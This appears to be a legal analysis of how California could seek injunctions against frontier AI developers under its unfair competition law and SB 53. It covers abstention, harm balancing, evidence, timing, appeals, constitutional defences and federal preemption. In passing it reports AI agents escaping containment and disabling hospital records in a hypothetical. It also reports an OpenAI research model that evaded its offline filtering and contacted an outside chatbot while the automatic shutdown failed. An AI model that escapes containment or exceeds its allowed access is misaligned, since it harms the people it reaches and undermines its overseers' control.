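In the California Court of Appeal's *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a class action under the UCL accused nursing home operators of failing to provide the 3.2 nursing hours per patient that the law required. To enforce that requirement, the judge would have had to work out which employees' hours counted at more than 20 facilities run by one operator alone, and a state department already had the power to enforce it and revoke licenses. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the appeal court agreed. It said a court may abstain when the case would require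 it to decide complex economic policy, when it would have to do an agency's job, or when an injunction would be burdensome to supervise and a better remedy exists.

One of the earlier cases it discussed is closer to the AI dispute. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, many insurers cut back on homeowner policies because the law made them provide earthquake coverage as well. A plaintiff asked a court to make 17 insurers start selling the policies again. The court refused because it would have had to assess how much risk each insurer was taking on and whether it could stay solvent. The nonprofits that want to freeze five AI companies are asking for something similar. A judge would have to decide how dangerous each company's next model might be and how much of that danger the public should accept.

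The Attorney General has a good reply in the California Court of Appeal's *Blue Cross of California, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2010, first issued December 2009). The Los Angeles City Attorney accused health insurers of waiting until customers made expensive claims before checking their applications properly, then looking for errors that would justify canceling their coverage. State law banned the practice. Two regulators had already settled with the insurers, one for a $10 million fine, and the insurers argued that the court should stay out.

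The court allowed the suit to continue. The Legislature had already made the policy choice by banning the practice, so the judge only had to enforce the ban. The judge also would not have to supervise the insurers after ordering them to stop, because the court could expect them to obey.

In both *Alvarado* and *Blue Cross*, the appeal court deferred to the trial judge's decision, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. A 2024 ruling, described in Horvitz & Levy's *A trial court may not abstain from adjudicating Unfair Competition Law* (2026), limits a trial judge's discretion to abstain. San Diego had sued Kaiser over inaccurate directories of doctors, and the trial judge abstained. The appeal court reversed because the statute set clear requirements and the city's suit complemented the regulator's work.

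The broken promise about the filter looks more like *Blue Cross*. The Legislature required large developers to follow their frameworks, and the judge would only need to find out whether the filter was running. The company could object that the Legislature never chose this safeguard, but the Legislature did make the company's own choice binding. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to stop the release, so the company can't point to a better remedy elsewhere.

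A framework that promises only "adequate" safeguards brings the case closer to *Alvarado*, because the judge would have to decide what is adequate. Claims under the UCL's unfair prong have the same weakness, and the lack of an AI regulator doesn't fully protect them. In a 1994 case about a $3 bank fee, the trial judge ordered the bank to charge no more than $1.73, and the appeals court reversed partly because regulating prices was a job for the Legislature.

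### Weighing the harm from a halted training run

Suppose the company whose agents disabled the hospital records is now training a new model. The agents have escaped twice more during the run, and the state asks the judge to pause training until the company can contain them. Containing them should take about 30 days.

The company would first point to the cost of idle computers. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a day costs $4.8 million and the full 30-day pause costs $144 million. This overstates the loss, because the company can save the partly trained model, resume later, and use the chips for other work during the pause. Falling behind competitors may matter more but is harder to value. If the injunction turns out to be a mistake, the company would probably get nothing back. Private plaintiffs normally have to post a bond to cover that risk, but California law exempts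 the state.

A judge deciding whether to halt training would give little weight to users' reliance, because nobody outside the company uses an unfinished model. Reliance would matter much more if the state wanted to withdraw a released model that hospitals and businesses depended on.

On the other side, only harm that the pause could prevent counts. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance that, during those 30 days, agents from this run will cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is five deaths. At about $13 million per life, close to the figure federal agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules, that comes to about $65 million.

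In 1986, the federal judge Richard Posner wrote a formula for this kind of decision. A judge should grant the injunction if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

where *p* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H* is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *D* is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. California judges don't have to calculate anything, but the California Supreme Court described the same goal in *IT Corp.*, which is to minimize the harm from a mistaken ruling.

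With *H* at $65 million and *D* at $144 million, the judge should pause the run if the state has more than about a 69 percent chance of winning. That threshold drops to about 18 percent if the experts' estimate of the danger is ten times too low, and rises to about 96 percent if it is ten times too high. Experts on AI risk often disagree by more than that, so a judge could justify almost any answer by choosing which expert to believe.

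The state would do better to emphasize smaller harms that have already happened, such as earlier break-ins by the company's agents. It could then cite the possibility of something much worse as further support, without making its case depend on it.

The balance of harms is harder to assess if a company has already paused training voluntarily, as OpenAI has with its most capable models. The company can hardly claim that a pause would be ruinous, but the state will also find it harder to explain why it needs an order immediately.

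### Proving the case with evidence the company holds

At this stage a judge can decide largely on declarations, but the evidence still has to be admissible. In the Uber case, the state cited several studies in its brief but never put them into evidence. The Court of Appeal upheld the injunction because the drivers' declarations and the companies' own evidence were enough without the studies. A suit against an AI developer that relied on news stories and other people's blog posts might not have enough other evidence to support an injunction.

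The company's own statements are the easiest evidence to use, because a court can generally admit them against it. Boone reports that the state's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. That gap is useful evidence of deception but weaker evidence of danger, because the undisclosed incidents may have been the minor ones.

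Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state would probably need internal messages and test logs to show that OpenAI actually foresaw the attack.

Redactions could hide the promise itself. A company might promise in its published framework to withhold any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test, but black out the level. The Attorney General can demand the full text with an investigative subpoena before suing. The nonprofits don't have that power and would have to wait for discovery.

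The company might refuse to disclose the score, claiming it is a trade secret. California's Evidence Code allows this unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A judge would more likely let the state's lawyers and experts see the score under an order not to reveal it. Holding back its best evidence is also risky for the company because, under the code, courts should distrust weaker evidence from a party that could have produced something stronger.

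An employee can fill some of the gaps in the evidence. An engineer who saw that the filter was off on launch day can swear to it, but one who only heard about it probably can't. SB 53's narrow whistleblower protection may not cover the engineer who saw it, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the state. The engineer may still have to be named in court, because an anonymous tip can start an investigation but is a poor basis for an injunction.

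Outside evaluators can explain what a model is capable of, and a judge may trust them more than either side's paid experts. Their usefulness depends on what the company let them test. An evaluator who tested a February version with its safeguards on can't say much about the April model without those safeguards. If the experts disagree, the judge can appoint a neutral one. The delay would be worthwhile if the company's promise depends on how dangerous the model is, but an expert on biological weapons isn't needed to determine whether the company switched on the filter.

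## How fast could an order arrive, and would it stay in force?

A California judge can issue an emergency order the day after the Attorney General asks for one. An order that lasts until trial takes longer. It came about three weeks after the suit began in a simple case against a delivery app, and about three months after in the case against Uber and Lyft. Developers can move faster than the court did in the Uber and Lyft case. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI stopped and restarted its most advanced training within about four weeks. An appeal also automatically suspends some kinds of injunction, so an order may not take effect even after the judge signs it.

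### One day's notice, then about three weeks

The fastest option is a temporary restraining order. Suppose the company with the unfinished filter plans to release its model on a Friday. Under California's court rules, the Attorney General's lawyers normally have to tell the company by 10 a.m. on Wednesday if they want a hearing on Thursday. A judge can accept less warning in exceptional circumstances, for instance if the company might respond by launching early. The launch date helps the lawyers show urgency, but they also need sworn evidence that serious harm would occur before an ordinary hearing could take place.

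Section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure limits how long a temporary restraining order can last. When a judge grants one without full notice, the hearing on a preliminary injunction must follow within 15 days, or 22 if the judge finds good cause. The state has to serve its papers on the company within five days, or sooner if the hearing is close. If the state isn't ready at the hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. The company is entitled to one postponement of at least 15 days to prepare its defense, but the order stays in force in the meantime, so a developer with a model ready to release would rarely want the extra time.

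If the judge refuses a restraining order, the state can still request a preliminary injunction by regular motion. It must serve the motion at least 16 court days before the hearing, or 18 if it serves the papers electronically, which is about three and a half weeks. The company must file its opposition nine court days before the hearing, so it could have less than two weeks to answer a motion that the state spent months preparing. These are minimums, and a judge with a full calendar or a complicated record will need more time. The order against Uber and Lyft came 46 days after the motion.

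Private plaintiffs, such as the four nonprofits suing five AI companies, would also have to post a bond under section 529, from which the state is exempt. If pausing one training run for 30 days could cost $144 million, an injunction against five companies until trial could cost them billions. A judge might set a much lower bond, but each company could object within five days that it was too small. If the judge agreed and the nonprofits couldn't raise the difference, the injunction would end.

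### How Los Angeles stopped a delivery app

Nestdrop ran a phone app that let medical marijuana patients in Los Angeles order deliveries from dispensaries. In 2013, the city's voters passed Proposition D, which banned most marijuana businesses and, as the city read it, almost all deliveries by car. City Attorney Mike Feuer sued Nestdrop in early December 2014. About three weeks later, a judge granted a preliminary injunction against its marijuana deliveries, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the injunction in early 2016 in *People ex rel. Feuer v. Nestdrop*.

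The case could move quickly because Nestdrop advertised its deliveries, so nobody had to investigate what it was doing, and the judge mainly had to decide what Proposition D meant. The Attorney General could hope for similar speed against a developer that had plainly promised a filter and openly launched without one. If the developer disputed whether its model was dangerous enough to need the filter, both sides would submit expert evidence, and the case would probably move as slowly as the Uber litigation or more slowly.

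The appeal took more than a year. The order against Nestdrop was a prohibition, which normally stays in force during an appeal, so the delay hurt the company.

### Florida's attempt to halt OpenAI's new models

Florida has asked for a pretrial order much like the one a California court might consider, and its case has moved slowly. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the Highlands County circuit court on June 1, names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state wants an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC, says the complaint asked the court to restrict the data OpenAI collects from minors and to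 stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The summary does not list any request to halt new models.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised a federal question by accusing it of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Judge Aileen Cannon took over the case, and Florida asked her on July 10 to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state said it cited the federal act only to show a violation of Florida's consumer protection law. It also accused OpenAI of trying to delay the litigation, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). On September 10, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the judge had returned the case because the federal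 court had no jurisdiction. By then, the dispute over where to hold the case had taken up most of the summer.

California could reduce the risk of its case moving to federal court by basing its UCL claim only on violations of state law, such as SB 53. A federal defense alone doesn't normally allow a developer to move a case there. But a state court has to stop work as soon as a defendant removes a case, even if the removal later proves improper, so a developer could still use removal to cancel a hearing. The state would be safer if it already had a restraining order. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a California court's restraining order survived the move to federal court, though the move did not extend the order's duration.

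On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, the state's term for a pretrial injunction. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, describes the main request as an order to stop OpenAI from developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails". The motion also asks the judge to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, Stan reported.

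The motion argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance on an unprecedented scale. It cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), it also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

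Florida's cleverest argument is that OpenAI has already endorsed the order. In its motion, Florida cites an OpenAI essay and a letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary, and claims that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". It also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, on the risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These statements make it harder for OpenAI to call the danger imaginary. But a company can support an industry-wide slowdown without accepting an order that binds only itself. OpenAI's spokesman made roughly that point to Axios when he called for policies that cover the whole industry.

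OpenAI could also object that the motion goes beyond the lawsuit. A pretrial injunction is supposed to protect the relief a plaintiff might win at trial, and a complaint about ChatGPT's effects on its users doesn't obviously support an order about training new models. Florida could respond by relying on its nuisance claim, but it would have a stronger response if it amended the complaint.

### OpenAI's four-week pause

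OpenAI had already announced a pause in training when Florida filed the motion. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), published the day before the filing, links the pause to an escape on September 20. While trying to answer a research question, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and about two and a half more hours passed before anyone ended the run.

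OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had confirmed and further tested its fixes. It planned a new training run rather than resuming training of the model that had escaped. On October 23, the company announced that it had restarted training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that internal use of the models resumed too. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months.

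A November account by Bot Mutiny, based on a Reuters story, places the pause after Florida's filing and describes it as ongoing. The earlier reports contradict both points. OpenAI paused training because of the September 20 escape, and it was training again more than three weeks before California sued. The pause therefore doesn't explain why California has not asked for a preliminary injunction.

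Florida's motion had been pending for 25 days when OpenAI restarted training. By mid-November, it had been pending for about as long as it took to get an order on the Uber motion. As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported a hearing or a ruling. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, but Bot Mutiny does not mention any request from them to halt development.

While it lasted, the pause probably weakened Florida's motion, since OpenAI could tell the judge there was nothing to stop. The restart now helps Florida, because OpenAI decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough, and Florida wants someone outside the company to make that decision. OpenAI can reply that it has fixed the fault and cut off internet access, so an order based on the September escape would address a problem that no longer exists.

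### Which orders an appeal suspends

A developer can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. Under section 916 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal generally suspends the order. California courts apply that rule to mandatory injunctions, which require an act, but not to prohibitory ones, which forbid an act. A company forced to rebuild its business during an appeal may not be able to undo the changes if it wins, whereas suspending a prohibition would let the company continue conduct that the judge had just found probably unlawful.

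The leading modern case is *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). A judge found that the county's supervisors had violated the state's open-meetings law when they appointed someone to a vacant seat on their board, and he ordered them to rescind the appointment. The California Supreme Court held that the order was mandatory because it required the board to remove a sitting supervisor, so the appeal had automatically suspended it. The court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the order only restored the situation before the unlawful vote. By the time it ruled, voters had elected the appointee to a full term.

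A developer would compare withdrawing a released model to removing the supervisor in *Daly*. The state would rely on another part of the opinion, where the court explained that a defendant can't avoid an order against further violations by arguing that its violations had become the status quo. The court discussed a 1916 case in which an order to stop running streetcars over certain tracks was prohibitory, even though the company was already running them.

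These principles would probably apply to AI orders as follows:

| Order | Likely category | Effect of an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release the model until the filter works | Prohibitory | The order stays in force |
| Stop a training run | Probably prohibitory | The order probably stays in force |
| Withdraw a released model | Disputed | Either side could win |
| Install a monitoring system | Mandatory | The appeal suspends the order |

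Training a model repeats the same operations for weeks, so an order to stop it resembles the order to stop the streetcars. The company would have to shut down its computers, but obeying almost any prohibition takes some action. The company has a stronger argument that the order compels action if the judge adds tasks, such as redesigning the test environment before training can resume. Florida's request is hard to classify because it is worded as a ban on development without independent guardrails, but OpenAI could call it an order to build guardrails and find someone to approve them.

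An order to withdraw a model is the hardest case. Each answer the model gives could count as another act in a continuing violation, which favors the state. But to comply, a company might have to cancel contracts, issue refunds and move hospitals or businesses to another product. The Uber order raised a similar problem, which the Court of Appeal left undecided. A judge could improve the order's chances of staying in force by forbidding the company to answer users' requests with the unfiltered model and leaving the other arrangements to the company.

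An order to install monitoring clearly requires the company to act. The state could instead ask the judge to make monitoring a condition, for example by forbidding the company to run hacking tests unless an outside monitor is watching. The company could then obey by not running the tests. An appeals court might still treat the order as requiring an act if the company couldn't realistically stop testing, because the order would in effect force it to accept the monitor.

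The automatic suspension also has statutory exceptions. If the judge appoints a receiver, which the UCL allows, an appeal suspends the appointment only if the company posts a bond. But a receiver takes control of property or a business, and few judges would appoint one when a monitor would be enough. Another exception covers orders that declare a building a nuisance and end a particular use of it. The legislators who wrote it surely had places like brothels in mind, but the state might try to use it against a data center where agents had repeatedly escaped during tests.

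The Court of Appeal can also suspend a prohibitory order at its discretion. It did so for Uber and Lyft ten days after the trial judge's order. In return, it required each chief executive to swear that the company had a plan to comply within 30 days if it lost. A developer could get similar terms by showing that its customers would suffer during the appeal, but it would have to persuade the judges, whereas filing an appeal suspends a mandatory order automatically.

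### What happens if the company disobeys

To punish a company for contempt, the state has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, that the order was valid and clear, and that the company knew about it, could obey it, and deliberately didn't. A company would struggle to argue that it couldn't stop a training run. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on September 20, an employee ended the run by hand.

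California lets a defendant disobey an order and argue afterward, in the contempt proceeding, that the order was invalid, but executives who guess wrong could go to jail. A cloud provider might not want to share the risk, since it could also be in contempt if it knew about the order and helped the company break it by continuing to host the model. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's motion asks the court to restrain Altman as well as the company. If granted, the motion would put him under a direct order.

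Section 17207 of the UCL adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under that law. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The state can collect this penalty in an ordinary civil suit, without proving contempt beyond a reasonable doubt. The penalty wouldn't apply to violations of an order that rests only on nuisance law.

The penalty is tiny for a frontier developer, so the threat of jail is a much stronger reason to obey. A company that kept an unfiltered model on sale for 100 days despite an order would owe at most $600,000 if violations were counted by the day. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $6,000 about every 19 seconds. The Attorney General might argue that each sale to a new customer was a separate violation, which could raise the total enormously. The company would answer that the Legislature chose a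 daily count for continuing conduct like this. The judge must consider the company's net worth under Section 17207, but the penalty still can't exceed $6,000 per violation.

### A calendar for a planned release

How much a court can do about an unfiltered model depends mainly on when the state finds out. The table counts days from launch and assumes the state wins each ruling. It allows one week to prepare a suit if the state learns of the problem before launch and two weeks if the state learns on launch day. For a problem discovered months later, it allows about four months of investigation, roughly what California needed before it sued OpenAI. The last two columns use the 46 days that the Uber motion took.

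| Event | Known two weeks before launch | Discovered on launch day | Discovered three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| State learns of the violation | Day −14 | Day 0 | Day 90 |
| State sues | Day −7 | Day 14 | Day 210 |
| Temporary restraining order | Day −6 | Day 15, but unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Preliminary injunction | Day 9 to 16 | Day 60 | Day 256 |
| Effect on the model | It never launches unfiltered | Customers use it for two months | The company may already have replaced it |

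The state is in the strongest position if an employee warns it before the launch. The restraining order then preserves a situation in which nobody outside the company depends on the model, and the later injunction is clearly prohibitory, so an appeal would not suspend it. The company's best response is probably to finish the filter. It could instead delete the promise from its framework in the week or so between learning of the suit and the planned launch, but an order worded around the filter itself would discourage that.

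Two weeks' warning before a release is a realistic assumption. On August 7, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a new model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, shows that GPT-6 Astra had launched by September 11, at most five weeks after the news of the delay. These dates are a useful test of timing even if nobody alleged that OpenAI broke a promise. A suit filed on August 7 would have produced a preliminary injunction around August 28 at Nestdrop's pace, but not until September 22 at the pace of the Uber motion, when the model was already in use.

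If an outside tester finds the missing filter on launch day, the state can easily show that it's missing, but still has to prove that the model is dangerous enough to need the filter. Customers start relying on the model immediately, which makes a judge less willing to order its withdrawal on a day's notice. The federal government can act without these steps, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A California order would arrive around day 60, and the company would appeal. If the Court of Appeal treated the withdrawal order as mandatory, the model could stay on sale until the appeal ended. The Uber appeal ended 73 days after the trial judge's order, and at that pace this one would end around day 133. If the appeal took as long as Nestdrop's, the model would stay on sale for more than a year after launch.

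If the state discovered a violation three months after a model's launch, the company would probably replace the model before a court could issue an injunction. An injunction on day 256 would come more than eight months after launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by September 11, at most about seven months later. The state would also struggle to explain why it needed an emergency order against a model that people had used since the spring without a known disaster. It could still seek penalties for the original release and ask the judge to cover the company's next model. To get an order covering the next model, it would need evidence that the company was likely to launch that model without its promised filter too.

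## Could the Constitution or federal law block the order?

Federal law overrides state law, so a developer that loses every argument about California law can still ask the judge to refuse the order. The company that released its April model without the promised filter on biological weapons requests would probably begin with the First Amendment. It could also argue that California cannot regulate a product sold nationwide, or that federal AI policy overrides a state order. As of early December 2026, none of these defenses looks strong enough to defeat a narrow order about one model. That could change, because a federal appeals court is considering how much California can make AI companies disclose, and bills in Congress would displace SB 53.

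### Whether an order against a model censors speech

A *prior restraint* is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. The California precedent closest to an AI model is the Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). Film studios had encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. A Norwegian, Jon Johansen, worked out the keys from a licensed company's software and posted a program that decrypted the films. Andrew Bunner put a copy of the program on his website. The industry's licensing body sued him and others for misusing trade secrets, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction against posting the program. The judge refused to ban links to other sites that carried it, because that would have been too broad.

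The court agreed with Bunner that code can be speech, since programmers use it to exchange ideas even though it also runs a machine. It still upheld the injunction. The order was content neutral because the trial judge issued it to protect property, not out of disagreement with Bunner's message. A content-neutral injunction is valid if it burdens "no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest". The court also held that the order was not a prior restraint, because it was content neutral and responded to Bunner's earlier unlawful conduct.

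California can't rely on this heavily. The court called its decision "quite limited" and only assumed that the trade secret claim was sound. After the case returned to the Court of Appeal, that court reversed the injunction in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left. Justice Carlos Moreno had also objected, in a separate opinion, that a complete ban on publishing particular information is censorship of a subject. The federal cases the majority relied on mostly limited where protesters could stand.

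The developer would argue that the order against it is harder to justify than the one against Bunner. A trade secret order protects property regardless of what the secret is, but the state wants the filter because of what the model's answers contain. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule that on its face singles out a subject is content based, even if the government's motive is innocent. *Bunner* relied largely on motive, and that part of its reasoning is less secure than it was in 2003.

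The Attorney General's best reply is that the company wrote the restriction itself. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source confidentiality and then printed his name. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from his suit, because a generally applicable law was enforcing a promise whose terms they had chosen. The company could answer that the source got damages, not an injunction, and that SB 53 forces developers to make promises. Both points have some merit, but California did not require this company to promise a filter.

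The state could also argue that the order survives even if it is content based. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let Congress ban training and expert advice for designated terrorist groups, including advice on peaceful activities. Preventing a biological attack is at least as serious an aim. In the nearest example involving weapons, a federal judge in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

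### Training, hosted access and published weights

The First Amendment defense is weakest against an order to stop training. A training run is a very large calculation that nobody outside the company reads, and if a court stops it because the company's agents keep breaking into other people's computers, the order has nothing to do with expression. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar New York from closing a bookstore as a nuisance when customers were using it for prostitution. A developer whose agents disabled three hospitals' records would likewise struggle to raise a First Amendment defense on the ground that its model also writes essays.

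Hosted access, where the company runs the model and users send it questions, is a harder case. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are anybody's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. Even if the answers aren't the company's speech, users have a constitutional interest in receiving information. That interest favors a narrow order over a broad one. Blocking biology questions until the filter works would burden far less speech than shutting down a service that millions of people use to write, study and argue about politics.

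Publishing the weights is closest to what Bunner did. Hardly anyone can read billions of numbers, but *Bunner* accepted that machine-readable code can express the same idea as the version people read, and researchers do study weights to learn how models work. The state would answer that it objects to what the file does when run, and that the company remains free to publish papers about the weights.

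For both kinds of release, the state does best under the UCL by suing before the launch. But under *Bunner*, it does best if the company has already done something unlawful, because earlier unlawful conduct was part of the reason the injunction in that case was not a prior restraint. A developer sued a week before its first launch could say that it has not yet broken any promise. The state would then need to rely on the company's commitment and on evidence of the danger, and to ask for an order that ends as soon as the filter works.

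### xAI's challenge to a California disclosure law

A developer could also challenge SB 53's requirement to publish a framework. If California can't compel the publication, the duty to comply with the published document may be struck down too. *xAI v. Bonta* is worth watching because it challenges another California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data covering 12 topics. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

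Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026. He treated the summaries as probable commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech. Under the usual test, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that advances it without going further than necessary. Bernal noted that consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and left open whether California had a better one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood; he had too little information to go further. He also thought the law was probably not unconstitutionally vague. The ruling decided very little, although a spokesperson for California's Department of Justice called it a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*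 (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013, the disclosure law xAI is challenging, remains in force, and the trial court has paused the rest of the case. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law closely fits that interest. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the court applied that test and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

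SB 53 would be easier to defend than AB 2013 in one respect, since preventing mass casualties is a much weightier purpose than helping customers compare products. But it is more open to the objection that it forces companies to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports required opinions on controversial subjects. A company's account of what counts as an unacceptable catastrophic risk looks more like an opinion than a list of datasets does.

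A ruling that the state can't compel companies to publish frameworks wouldn't settle a case about the missing filter. SB 53's requirement to "comply with" a framework regulates conduct, and the state would argue that it can stand without the duty to publish. If that argument failed, the state could still rely on nuisance law or on a fraud claim over what the company chose to say.

AB 2013 also helps the Attorney General slightly on California law. It has no penalties, and Popular AI notes that a legislative committee named the UCL as the likely way to enforce it. So legislators expect the UCL to be used to enforce AI statutes, at least those without their own penalties.

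### Whether California would be regulating other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place excessive burdens on interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. A developer would argue that a San Francisco judge who orders the withdrawal of a model used in all 50 states is making policy for the other 49.

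*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument much harder. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, or born to mothers kept that way. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban in effect regulated how farmers elsewhere housed their pigs. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule. By the same reasoning, California could forbid the sale of an unfiltered model to Californians even if the company found it easier to add the filter for everyone.

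The producers also argued that the burden on trade clearly exceeded the local benefits, and lost by only one vote. Five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh that burden against a moral interest in how farmers treat animals. A developer could still try this argument, but the local benefit would be easier to weigh than animal welfare, because the filter is supposed to prevent deaths in California.

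But *Ross* concerned sales inside California, and an order withdrawing the model everywhere would also stop sales in New York. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that gave artists a royalty when a Californian resold their work, because it applied to sales in other states, even though the sellers lived in California. *Ross* casts doubt on that reasoning without overruling it, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind California's own courts.

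The state could avoid the problem by asking the judge to block only users in California, but that would be a poor safeguard. Users can disguise their location with cheap software, and someone in Nevada could build a weapon and release it in Los Angeles. A judge would therefore have a local reason for a wider order, particularly if managers in San Francisco decided to switch the filter off. A judge would also have a local reason if an unsafe test on computers in Texas let AI agents attack California hospitals. In each case, the state should prove that a California-only order would fail.

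### Where federal AI law stands

Under the rule of preemption, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order directed the U.S. Attorney General to create a group to challenge those laws in court. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) followed on January 9.

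Neither document suspends any California law. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that executive orders don't preempt state law on their own. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department first has to identify a state law and refer it to the Justice Department, which then has to sue and win. Commerce was due to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. It had not done so when the Justice Department brought its first case in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

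That case concerned Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) pointed out was the only state AI law named in the executive order. The department's complaint relied on equal protection, objecting that the law exempts algorithms meant to promote diversity, and did not argue that Colorado was burdening other states. SB 53 has no comparable exemption, so the complaint is a poor model for a suit against it. Manatt lists SB 53 among the task force's possible targets under the First Amendment, on the theory that state rules interfere with models' output, but SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a model must output. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no report of a federal suit against the act.

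A developer might still argue that an injunction would frustrate the President's policy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), holding that only federal law, not the enforcement priorities of federal officers, can preempt state law.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this ban could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

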